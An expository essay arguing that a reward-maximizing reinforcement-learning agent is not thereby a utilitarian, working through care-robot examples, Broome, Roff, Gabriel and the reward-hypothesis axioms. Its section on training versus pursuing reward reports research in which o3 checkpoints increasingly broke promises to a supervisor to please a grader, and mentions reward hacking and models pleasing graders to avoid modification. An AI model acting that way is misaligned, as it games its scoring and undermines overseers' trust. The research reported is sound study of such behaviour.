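# Summing reward over time within one agent and summing welfare across persons

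## Reward, return, utility and welfare defined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the program to maximize the total of its rewards over time. Classical utilitarianism is a moral theory, worked out mainly in Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, counting everybody. Both involve maximizing a sum, and the two formulas look so similar that some writers have concluded that a program trained this way is a kind of utilitarian. Whether they are right depends first on what the symbols in each sum stand for. The word "utility" makes this harder to settle because it has been used for several different things.

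### States, actions and rewards

To engineers, an agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward.

Suppose a care robot looks after two people, Ann and Bob. The state might include the robot's position, its battery charge and the list of jobs still to do. Its actions include fetching Ann's medicine and helping Bob out of bed. The reward might be the number of tasks the robot completes. Designers can choose any length for a timestep, and for this robot it is a day.

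The rewards come from a reward function, which the designers write by hand or train from data. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the current state and action and is called a Markov reward. By convention, the reward function belongs to the environment, even if the chip that computes it is inside the robot, because the function sets the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, a primer for programmers, describes the reward as a number indicating "how good or bad the current world state is". Here "good" means only that the function assigns a high reward, so a designer can set up a valid learning problem by giving a robot +1 for every glass it knocks over.

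One run of the agent from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and T is the last step. Designers often multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks the later it comes, which is called discounting and keeps the sum finite when a run has no end.

The world is uncertain, and the agent may choose partly at random, so the same agent can end up with different returns on different runs. What training tries to raise is therefore an average. Call the agent's rule for choosing actions its policy, π, and call one complete sequence of states and actions a history, h. The probability of a history is a product: the chance of its starting state, times the chance that the policy picks each action in it, times the chance that the environment answers each action with the state that comes next.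 The expected return weights the return of every possible history by that probability and adds up the results:

J(π) = Σ P(h | π) × G(h), summed over all histories h

Suppose the robot will complete four tasks on each of two days unless its motor fails overnight, which has a probability of 0.25. Its return is 8 with probability 0.75 and 4 with probability 0.25, so its expected return is 6 + 1 = 7. No single run produces a return of 7, but an agent that maximizes expected return will choose this plan over one that is certain to return 6.

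Such an agent, called a reward maximizer, is an idealization. Training pushes a policy towards higher expected return but usually stops well short of the maximum, so a real trained system may behave quite differently.

### Two meanings of "utility"

In plain English, utility means usefulness. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, narrowed the word to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. The philosopher John Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, describes how the economist W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s, and how later economists shifted the word's meaning from a thing's tendency to do a person good to the good itself. In this usage, a person's utility is her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, at a particular time or as a whole.

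Economists then gave "utility" a second, technical meaning. Broome's *Lessons from economics* describes a utility function as assigning numbers to options so that one option gets a higher number than another if and only if the person prefers it. Anyone with orderly preferences therefore maximizes her utility by definition. A woman who prefers to give her brother a kidney maximizes her utility by doing so, even though she may well be worse off.

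Broome thinks the ambiguity is most harmful when gambles are involved. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, she has a utility function that assigns each gamble the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. This function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Changing the zero or the unit preserves ratios of differences, so if the step from A to B is twice the step from C to D on one version of the function, it is twice as large on all of them. A scale that carries this much information looks like a measure of something, and many economists took it for a measure of welfare.

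The theorem does not support that step. Broome calls the assumption behind it Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have made it in 1738, and points out that it has odd consequences. Suppose the goodness of a day for someone is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. On Bernoulli's Hypothesis, one hour for certain is as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Quite plausibly, the certain hour is better. If so, her utility rises more and more slowly as her welfare rises, and the two are different quantities.

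By 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow had noted that one could just as well use the square of von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale and describe the person as maximizing the expected value of the square root of this new scale. The original scale is more convenient for describing choices under risk, but that doesn't make it the right scale for deciding how to share out income. John Harsanyi, another economist, argued in 1975 that the function must show how much importance people attach to their various goals because it is a utility function. Broome objects that this infers what the function measures from its name. He accepts that there is a better defence of Bernoulli's Hypothesis, built on Harsanyi's own mathematical work, so utility might still track welfare, but showing that it does requires an argument that doesn't rest on the name.

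The return of a reinforcement-learning agent is a utility in the technical sense and has no built-in link to utility in the older sense. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start from preferences among histories, or among gambles over histories, and work out when a sum of rewards can represent them. This requires one condition beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The preferences can belong to the agent or, as they consider common in practice, to a designer who sends the agent a learning signal to get something done. The care robot fits the second case. Its return represents its designers' preference for completed tasks, and a high return is no evidence that life is going well for the designers, Ann, Bob or the robot.

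### The sum over persons

If w₁ is the first person's welfare, w₂ the second's and so on up to n people, the utilitarian total is

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Economists usually write this sum with u's in place of the w's, and this notation causes the confusion. The formula is an example of a social welfare function, a rule that combines individuals' welfare into one number for the group. Sum-ranking is the principle that one outcome is better than another if and only if its total welfare is greater. Utilitarianism also needs a claim about which acts are right. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, splits the theory into the thesis that an act is right if and only if it brings about the best available state of the world and the thesis that the goodness of a state is the sum over all people.

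Bentham described both kinds of sum before the modern notation existed. He held that a community is a fictitious body whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". In the procedure he gives in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, someone judging an act that affects a community first adds up the pleasures and the pains it would bring one person, both at first and later, and takes the balance. They repeat this for everyone else whose interests are at stake, add up the good balances and the bad balances separately, and compare the two totals. Bentham moves from adding within one person's life to adding across people without remarking that the two might need different justifications. He did not expect anyone to follow this procedure before every moral judgment, but he wanted it kept in view as a standard.

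Edgeworth (1879), in *The Hedonical Calculus*, defined the greatest possible happiness as the greatest possible value of ∫∫∫ dn dt dp, where dn stands for a sentient individual, dt for an instant of time and dp for a just-perceivable increment of pleasure. The integral sums the amount of pleasure over time and across individuals.

### A grid of persons and days

A diagram in Broome's *The value of living longer* separates summing over time from summing across persons. It shows the welfare of a whole country as a stack of lines, one for each person, with time running from left to right. Each line carries a graph of that person's welfare from birth to death. If time is divided into days, the diagram becomes a grid with one row per person and one column per day.

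The grid for Ann and Bob over two days has four cells. Suppose the robot's designers can choose between three plans. Under Plan A, the robot spends most of its time on Ann, whose jobs are quick. Under Plan B, it divides its time more evenly. Under Plan C, it spends the whole first day on one long outing with Ann and the whole second day on one with Bob.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan A:** Ann | 5 | 5 |
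| **Plan A:** Bob | 1 | 1 |
| **Plan B:** Ann | 3 | 3 |
| **Plan B:** Bob | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Plan C:** Ann | 6 | 0 |
| **Plan C:** Bob | 0 | 6 |

The entries are amounts of welfare, on the assumption that a single scale fits both people and both days, which is true only under demanding conditions. The grid doesn't show the robot's reward, which is the number of tasks completed each day. An outing counts as one task however much good it does.

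| | Robot's reward, day 1 and day 2 | Return | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4, 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Plan B | 3, 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Plan C | 1, 1 | 2 | 12 |

Plan A has the highest return, followed by B and then C, while A and C tie for the highest total welfare and B has the lowest. Plan C is therefore the worst plan for a reward maximizer but as good as any for a utilitarian. It is a coincidence that Plan A comes first, or ties for first, on both measures. If Bob's two entries under Plan A changed from 1 to −10, its total welfare would fall from 12 to −10, but its return would stay at 8 because returns can be calculated from a task counter alone.

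The designers could make the robot's return equal total welfare under every plan by setting the robot's reward each day to the sum of that day's column. Its rewards would then be 6 and 6 under Plan A, 5.5 and 5.5 under Plan B, and 6 and 6 under Plan C. But the two measures would agree because of what the designers put into the reward function, not because rewards were added over time.

The same notation can describe a sum over time or a sum across people. Under Plan C, the list "6, 0" gives both Ann's welfare on two successive days and Ann's and Bob's welfare on the first day. Schwarz's textbook uses such lists in both ways within one chapter, first for one person's pleasure from day to day and then for different people's utilities, and the algebra looks alike in both cases.

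The grid also shows how much Broome's warning about "utility" matters. Treat each person's welfare over the two days as the sum of the row, so that Plan A gives Ann 10 and Bob 2. Suppose that both dislike risk, and that the square root of each person's welfare represents that person's preferences among gambles. Putting these preference utilities into W = u₁ + u₂ gives about 4.58 for Plan A, 4.69 for Plan B and 4.90 for Plan C. Plan B now ranks above Plan A, and Plan C no longer ties with Plan A. The ranking has changed, although nobody's welfare has, because the sum now uses a different quantity that is also called utility.

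### Times, persons and possible outcomes

Broome's *Weighing Goods* (2017), first published in 1991, gives a general description in which good occurs at locations along three dimensions: people, times and "states of nature", the various ways the world might turn out. One can add good, or combine it in some other way, along each dimension. Bentham's list of what makes a pleasure more or less valuable already touches all three, since it includes "extent" (the number of persons affected), duration and certainty. Edgeworth's three integral signs also cover people and time, but his third variable is the degree of pleasure rather than chance.

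An agent's return is a sum over times, and its expected return is a sum over times and possible outcomes. The utilitarian total W is a sum over persons. Broome calls someone who adds up every cell in the grid of persons and times a "complete utilitarian". A plain sum comes out the same whether she adds over persons or times first, but for other rules the order can matter a good deal.

The unreliable motor adds the third dimension. Suppose that under Plan A the motor has a one in four chance of failing overnight, and that if it fails, neither Ann nor Bob gets anything from the second day. Plan A now needs two grids, one totalling 12 for when the motor works and one totalling 6 for when it fails. A utilitarian who weights these totals by their probabilities, and so is neutral about risk to welfare, as in Bernoulli's Hypothesis, gets 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, less than Plan B's certain 11. This calculation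 uses eight entries, one for each combination of person, day and outcome. The robot's expected return from Plan A is 7, still more than Plan B's 6, and calculating it takes only four entries, because there are two days and two outcomes but only one agent.

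## The argument that a reward maximizer is a utilitarian

The case for calling a reward maximizer a utilitarian rests on three premises:

1. The agent chooses whatever maximizes its expected total reward.
2. Reward marks what is good, as pleasure does.
3. To maximize total good is to be a utilitarian.

Roff (2020) defends this view at length in *Expected Utilitarianism*. She holds that reinforcement learning builds into a machine "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism", the theory that an act is right if and only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain. On her account, the utilitarian and the learning agent both choose a present action by estimating how much good will follow from it. Both also need something to stand for the good, since defining the good as whatever is good would be circular. Utilitarians have traditionally used pleasure, and the agent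 uses its reward. Roff argues that the engineers' version of maximizing utility is just the moral philosophers' logic in mathematical form, in reply to those who would object that the two groups mean different things by it.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Roff with approval but makes a weaker claim. He thinks it will probably be easier to align AI with moral theories that share its structure of maximizing reward over time under uncertainty, and his main example is act utilitarianism. This claim does not imply that the agent is already a utilitarian. Gabriel worries that engineers who hope to build the system now and choose its morality later may find that their methods have made some moralities harder to implement than others.

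### Bentham's seven dimensions

The resemblance is at its closest in Bentham's account of how to measure pleasure. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less. To compare them with an agent's return, write the discounted return from step t onwards as

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor.

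| Bentham's dimension | Counterpart in the expected return |
|---|---|
| Intensity | Size of the reward at a timestep |
| Duration | Number of timesteps on which the reward recurs |
| Certainty | Probability of receiving the reward |
| Propinquity (nearness in time) | Discount factor |
| Fecundity (the chance that pleasure leads to more pleasure, or pain to more pain) | Later rewards with the same sign |
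| Purity (the chance that the opposite feeling does not follow) | Absence of later rewards with the opposite sign |
| Extent (the number of persons affected) | None |

Suppose that fetching Ann's medicine earns the care robot a reward of 1 today and has an even chance of leaving her well enough for the robot to complete two extra tasks with her tomorrow, each also worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the action contributes 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 to the robot's expected return. This sum includes Bentham's intensity, certainty, propinquity and fecundity. If Ann's recovery would also cheer Bob up, Bentham would repeat the calculation for Bob and add the result. The robot's figure would stay at 1.9 unless its designers had included Bob's mood in the reward function.

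Bentham makes a distinction similar to the one engineers draw between a reward and the value of an action. He says that fecundity and purity strictly belong to the act rather than the pleasure, because they concern what comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the reward function likewise scores only the present step, and many agents use a separate value function to estimate the rewards likely to follow.

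### Training on reward and pursuing reward

The reward maximizer is an idealization, but people in the field often write as if real trained systems fit it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, states flatly that the method maximizes reward. Its example is a model that earns some reward for correct answers and some for putting its answers in a box. While the problems are still too hard, the model learns to box its answers, so its format reward reaches the maximum but its accuracy stays near zero.

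That is a fair description of what the training does to the model's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the model is aiming at reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it usually isn't. His argument covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, in the common case where the agent has no built-in model of its environment. In the simplest of these methods, training changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, after each action by

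Δθ = α × G_t × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where α sets the size of the step and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action just taken more likely in that state. A large positive return produces a large change in that direction, and a negative return reverses it. The return appears in the update rule, which is part of the engineers' training code. The policy need not receive the return as an input or contain any representation of it.

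Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the routines that led the robot to notice the trash and pick it up. Turner argues that if the robot later works out what the button does, it will have no motive to seize the button, because it has no history of acting to get it pressed.

One reply is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as a tidy floor. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that make fitness their goal. He accepts that an agent could come to pursue reward, and that some people do something similar, but he doesn't think this happens by default.

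*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case that fits his view, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The paper's own experiments point the other way. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

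A model aiming for a high score and a model aiming to do what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader, the program that scores them, rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents that reverse these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task in which they could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

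| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding task completion | Broke the promise when they had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the amount varied by task. To check the method, the team built models to please a known party (the grader, the users or the company's leadership). On a set of short programming tasks, the measurements identified the right party each time.

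This is strong evidence that beliefs about reward can drive a trained model's choices, at least in coding tasks and before safety training. There are signs of this elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its Claude Fable 5 model had an internal representation of the grader, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But their definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and it is hard to distinguish such a model from one that pleases the grader as an end in itself. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one model reasoned at such length about what its testers wanted it to think that its reasoning could be interpreted in almost any way.

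Turner has since granted that results on reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend) "kinda" show a model optimizing for reward, though not in his sense. He objects to comparing such models with the people of Hanoi who farmed rats in 1902 to collect a government bounty on rat tails. The farmers already wanted money before the bounty, but a model doesn't start out wanting reward.

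Even a model that cares about its score may not care about the sum in the argument. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes some models that would seek reward over the whole episode, others that would seek only the return credited to their current action, and others that would seek deployment regardless of reward. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is common with language models, seeking the episode's reward and seeking the return on each action lead to the same behaviour, so training can't favour one over the other. Redwood also thinks it "far from certain" that training will produce any of these models. The fact that a system was trained on reward therefore doesn't show that it is a reward maximizer, although the late version of o3 came close to being one on some tasks.

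### Reward and pleasure

The second premise gets its appeal from psychology. Gabriel quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, as suggesting that rewards might be analogous to pleasure and pain in a biological system. The analogy is reasonable as a description of how rewards, pleasure and pain shape behaviour. But hedonist utilitarianism depends on a claim about value, that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and philosophers have disputed this for centuries.

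Designers stipulate a reward function, so there is no such argument to have about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* mentions the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. A designer could reward an agent for increasing that number, and the agent would be as much a reward maximizer as any other.

Roff recognizes that the designer chooses the reward, and calls this a normative choice. She argues that whoever writes an objective implicitly treats it as good, all things considered. That may be true of a careful designer, but the designer is then the one judging what is good. The claim is also often false, because designers reward what they can measure. For example, the model that learned to put wrong answers in boxes earned reward for something nobody valued much.

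Some recent evidence connects reward with something like welfare inside language models. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes training several models in a maze whose features had no positive or negative associations, then extracting the patterns of internal activity that went with rewarded and punished runs. Adding the punishment pattern to a model's activity during unrelated tasks made the model describe its own state in negative terms, refuse more and keep backtracking. The reward pattern was nearly the opposite of the punishment pattern.

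This looks more like pleasure and pain than a bare number does. However, the patterns had much the same effects in models that had not yet been through the maze, and the results largely held when the team trained the models on examples instead of rewards. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning draws on the model's existing representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything. Doing well relative to a goal is also not enough to be good in the utilitarian's sense, since a robot whose goal is to knock over glasses does well when it knocks them over.

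### Maximizing a total for oneself

Even if reward were the agent's pleasure and the agent maximized it, that would make the agent a hedonist but not necessarily a utilitarian, because someone who cares only about their own pleasure also maximizes a total. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, treated such egoism as a rival method of ethics.

Two of Roff's illustrations fit the egoist better. One is a person who jumps a queue because it will bring them more pleasure than waiting. An act utilitarian would have to subtract the annoyance and delay of everyone behind them, and might well conclude that they should wait. The other is the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user any pleasant experiences they like while they float in a tank. Roff compares plugging into it with reward hacking, and says that a rational utility maximizer would do it. An egoistic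 hedonist would, but a utilitarian nurse with a ward full of patients has a good reason not to, even if she accepts that pleasure is all that matters, because her patients' pleasures and pains count too.

Bentham's text supports the same distinction. To show that his method is not new, he points out that people value a piece of land by how long they will have it, how certain they are to get it and how soon. He says people do this whenever they see their own interest clearly. The dimensions that match the return are thus the ones he found in ordinary self-interest, and extent makes the calculation utilitarian.

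Roff concedes most of this. She writes that utilitarianism is not a doctrine of egoism, and that a reinforcement-learning agent has no moral sentiments and "is not a priori social". If so, she should conclude that the agent calculates as a utilitarian does but counts different things. Gabriel's claim is easier to defend, but it applies to a wider family of theories than he suggests. Any theory that maximizes something over time under uncertainty has the structure he describes, including egoism and the theory about goats.

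### Five commitments

Whether an agent is a utilitarian depends on several questions that can have different answers. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide the theory into three parts: consequentialism, which judges actions by the states of affairs they lead to; welfarism, which judges states of affairs by people's welfare; and sum-ranking, which adds the welfare up. A view can include one part without another. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, gives the example of judging a state by the welfare of its worst-off member, which is welfarist but involves no adding.

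The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits classical utilitarianism more finely, into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Two of these claims, maximizing and equal consideration (impartiality), matter a good deal for reward maximizers. Adding them to the three-part division gives five commitments.

| Commitment | What it requires | A view that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
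| Maximizing | Choosing the best available option | Any option that is good enough will do |
| Judging by outcomes | Judging a choice only by the value of what results | Breaking a promise is wrong in itself |
| Welfarism | Valuing outcomes only by individuals' welfare | Beauty and knowledge are also good in themselves |
| Sum-ranking | Ranking outcomes by total welfare | The worst-off person's welfare decides |
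| Impartiality | Giving equal benefits equal weight, whoever receives them | One's own welfare counts for more |

Sum-ranking is impartial only among the people included in the sum, since a plain sum doesn't change when two of them swap welfare levels. A father who adds up only his own family's welfare is adding across persons without being impartial.

The five commitments leave open what welfare consists of, so it could be either happiness or the satisfaction of desires. Much of the dispute over Sen's account is about this question. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, objects that Sen attributes a desire-satisfaction view to Sidgwick, when Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all meant happiness.

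### Maximizing

Of the five, a reward maximizer has maximizing by definition, but a real trained system maximizes only as far as its training succeeds. Designers can also weaken maximizing on purpose. Gabriel mentions satisficing, which means aiming only for enough of something, and "quantilizers", a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that makes an agent indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes.

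Writing "enough" into the reward function still leaves the robot a maximizer. Suppose the care robot gets 1 for any day on which it completes at least three tasks and 0 otherwise. Plan A, with four tasks a day, and Plan B, with three, now both return 2 over two days, so the robot gains nothing from the fourth task. If Plan A carries a one in four risk that the motor will fail overnight, its expected return is 1.75 and the robot will choose Plan B. The robot now maximizes the expected number of adequate days instead of the number of tasks, and it would go to great lengths to make an adequate day slightly more likely.

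### Judging by outcomes, rules and rights

A reward maximizer need not judge actions only by their outcomes. It compares policies by their expected reward, but rewards can depend on the actions themselves. Classical utilitarians hold that breaking a promise can be wrong only because of its effects, whereas the robot's designers can deduct 5 from its reward whenever it breaks a promise, whatever happens next, provided the state includes a record of its promises.

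A philosopher might reply that the broken promise is itself part of the outcome. Some argue that any plausible moral theory can be recast as consequentialism in this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the label would then mean little. Likewise, the formula for the return doesn't establish that an agent judges by outcomes in the utilitarian's sense, because that depends on what its designers put into the reward function.

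Maximizing a sum of rewards does involve trade-offs. Suppose Bob has told the robot to stay out of his bedroom, and the designers deduct 5 for each entry. If going in would allow the robot to complete six more tasks, it gains 6 and loses 5, so it goes in. A deduction of 100 would prevent that. But suppose a faulty sensor will make the robot wander into the room twice tomorrow unless it resets the sensor today, which it can only do from inside the room. Ignoring discounting and other rewards, the robot loses 100 by going in today and 200 by staying out, so it goes in.

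The robot is treating Bob's right as a goal, which is to keep the number of violations low. The encyclopedia calls moral theories like this a "utilitarianism of rights". Nozick instead treated rights as side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, even the goal of fewer violations. On his view, the robot must stay out today.

Engineers can also keep the rule separate from the reward, by solving

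maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where C(π) is the expected number of violations under policy π and d is the most that the designers will allow. This stops the robot from buying entries with completed tasks, but it still adds violations up over time. With d = 1 in the sensor case, the constraint actually requires the robot to enter today, because staying out would lead to two violations. With d = 0, no policy qualifies.

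A filter on individual actions comes closer to Nozick's idea. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) discusses "shields", which monitor an agent as it runs and block forbidden actions, and proposes applying such a hard filter before any other ethical reasoning. A filter that blocks deliberate entry keeps the robot out today regardless of what the sensor does tomorrow.

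In practice, the rule is hard to write. Ghasemi and Crowley consider rule-based methods brittle because someone has to encode the principles in advance, and new situations will not fit them. Gabriel makes a similar complaint about constrained optimization, and adds that agents trained with it tend to respect their constraints only approximately. These are serious obstacles to building a machine that reliably respects rights, but they don't show that reinforcement learning requires judging by outcomes alone. A filtered agent can still choose whichever remaining action has the highest expected return, so it can be a maximizer while following rules that no utilitarian would accept as basic.

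## Why one agent's rewards can be added over time

Penalties and filters change what a reinforcement-learning agent pursues, but the agent still adds up its rewards. The usual justification for adding them is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward the agent receives.

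Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is just one desired way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true, because designers can give the agent +1 whenever it does the desired thing and −1 whenever it doesn't (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*). But a goal usually ranks the alternatives too. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of a small grid with an exit and a fire. The goal "reach the exit as fast as possible" picks out the best behaviour, but it leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences among histories, which settle such questions. A sum of Markov rewards can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions.

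### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Four of the five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choice under risk. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone can be equally happy with the apple or the banana, but finding justice and mercy impossible to compare violates completeness. Under transitivity, anyone who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate must also prefer the apple to the chocolate, which rules out cyclic preferences.

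Independence concerns gambles that share a possible result. Suppose one coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. If both coins have the same chance of landing heads, anyone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, whatever that chance is, because the coins differ only in what they give on heads.

Continuity requires that if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a gamble between the apple and the chocolate exactly as good as a banana for certain. A person who would not accept any risk of death, however tiny, for a dollar violates this axiom.

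Psychologists have found that people's behavior often violates these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from what the person does to pursue it.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms have a utility function u, which gives each complete history a number. This is already enough to produce a sum. Let the reward for each step be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far:

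reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If the utility of the empty history is 0 and the reward for each step is the change in utility, the intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added, leaving the utility of the whole history. The reward hypothesis is then true, but only because the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. Bowling and colleagues need a condition on time to get a Markov reward.

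### The condition on time

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the care robot has a good week, A, or a bad week, B. The designers can add a day t, on which the robot fetches Ann's medicine, before either week. In the simplest case, the condition requires them to be indifferent between adding it before A and adding it before B, so the medicine day must be worth the same whatever follows it.

If later rewards count for less, the designers will care, because putting a day in front of a week delays it, and it is worse to delay the good week. The general condition, temporal γ-indifference, compensates by changing the odds. For each step t there must be a discount γ, between 0 and 1, such that the designers are indifferent between these two gambles for every A and B:

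- t then A, with probability 1/(1+γ), or else B
- t then B, with probability 1/(1+γ), or else A

Since the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its results, indifference means, after multiplying through by 1+γ, that

u(t then A) + γu(B) = u(t then B) + γu(A)

Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t then A) = u(t) + γu(A)

Let r(t) = u(t) be the reward for t. If we apply the equation again to the first step of A, then to the next, and so on, we get r(t₁) + γ₁r(t₂) + γ₁γ₂r(t₃) + …, a discounted sum of rewards that each depend only on the current step. If every γ is 1, this is the plain sum.

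The same paper gives an algorithm for finding the rewards. Suppose the designers prefer a day with an outing to a day fetching medicine, and either to no days at all. Let the outing day have a utility of 10 and the empty history 0. If they value a certain medicine day as much as a 40% chance of an outing day and a 60% chance of nothing, the medicine day's reward is 4. If they value two medicine days in a row as much as a 76% chance of an outing day and a 24% chance of nothing, the two days together have a utility of 7.6. That utility equals 4 + 4γ, where γ is the discount after a medicine day, so γ is 0.9.

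Given these answers, a medicine day followed by an outing must be worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so the designers should find a 10 in 13 chance of that pair of days exactly as good as a certain outing day. If they don't, their preferences break one of the five conditions, and no Markov reward represents them.

### Memorylessness, additivity and the discount

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result a year earlier by asking how much of the past the designers can ignore. Their memorylessness axiom requires that the way an agent arrived in a state make no difference to how the designers rank its possible futures from there. One might expect this to yield a sum of rewards, but it gives something looser:

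u(t then A) = r(t) + m(t) × u(A)

where m(t) is any positive multiplier. A quiz-show contestant who wins the right to double all her later prizes still ranks those prizes in the same order, but each now adds twice as much to her total. To make every multiplier 1, and so get the plain sum, they need a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. One of its consequences is a form of separability: if some parts of a history are already settled, the agent can ignore them and improve each of the others independently.

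For some goals, such as winning at chess or freestyle swimming, only the final state matters, whereas in figure skating the whole performance counts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that for goals that depend only on the final state, the sum of rewards reduces to the value of the last state minus the value of the first.

Bowling and colleagues prove that their condition on time is equivalent to the additivity axiom when γ is fixed at 1, and to the memorylessness axiom when γ can be any nonnegative number, even above 1.

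Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and adds three more. Two policies that lead to the same behaviour must be equally good, the ranking of plans must not change once the agent has taken the step they share, and the distant future must eventually stop mattering. Preferences can satisfy all seven axioms without fitting any constant discount, though most engineers use one.

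His example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but never climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and walking one more step first is worth 70. With a constant discount of 0.9, the reward r for a step along the middle path must satisfy

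70 = r + 0.9 × 80

so r = −2, and walking there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 instead of 0. From the high path, heading down at once is worth 70 and waiting a step is worth 60. The same calculation gives a reward of −3 a step and a total of −30 instead of 50. The high path, which should be better than the middle one, comes out worse, and Pitis proves that this reversal happens at every constant discount. Letting the discount vary solves the problem. For example, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path give 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for waiting a step and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 for staying forever.

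Pitis also shows that a constant discount can always reproduce the best policy and its value. It can still misrank other policies, which matters because trained agents usually fall short of the best one.

### A task that needs memory

Suppose the care robot makes lunch on Monday and Tuesday, and each day it can serve soup or curry. The designers want a different dish each day and don't mind which comes first. Let a and b be Monday's rewards for soup and curry, and c and d Tuesday's. The two varied menus have returns of a + d and b + c, and the two repetitive menus have returns of a + c and b + d. Each pair of returns adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards can give both varied menus higher returns than both repetitive ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales c and d.

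This is a version of an example from Abel and colleagues, in which an agent with two states and two actions must take a different action in each state. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To find out how common such tasks are, they generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets at a time, and checked whether any Markov reward could make exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. Their algorithm quickly finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

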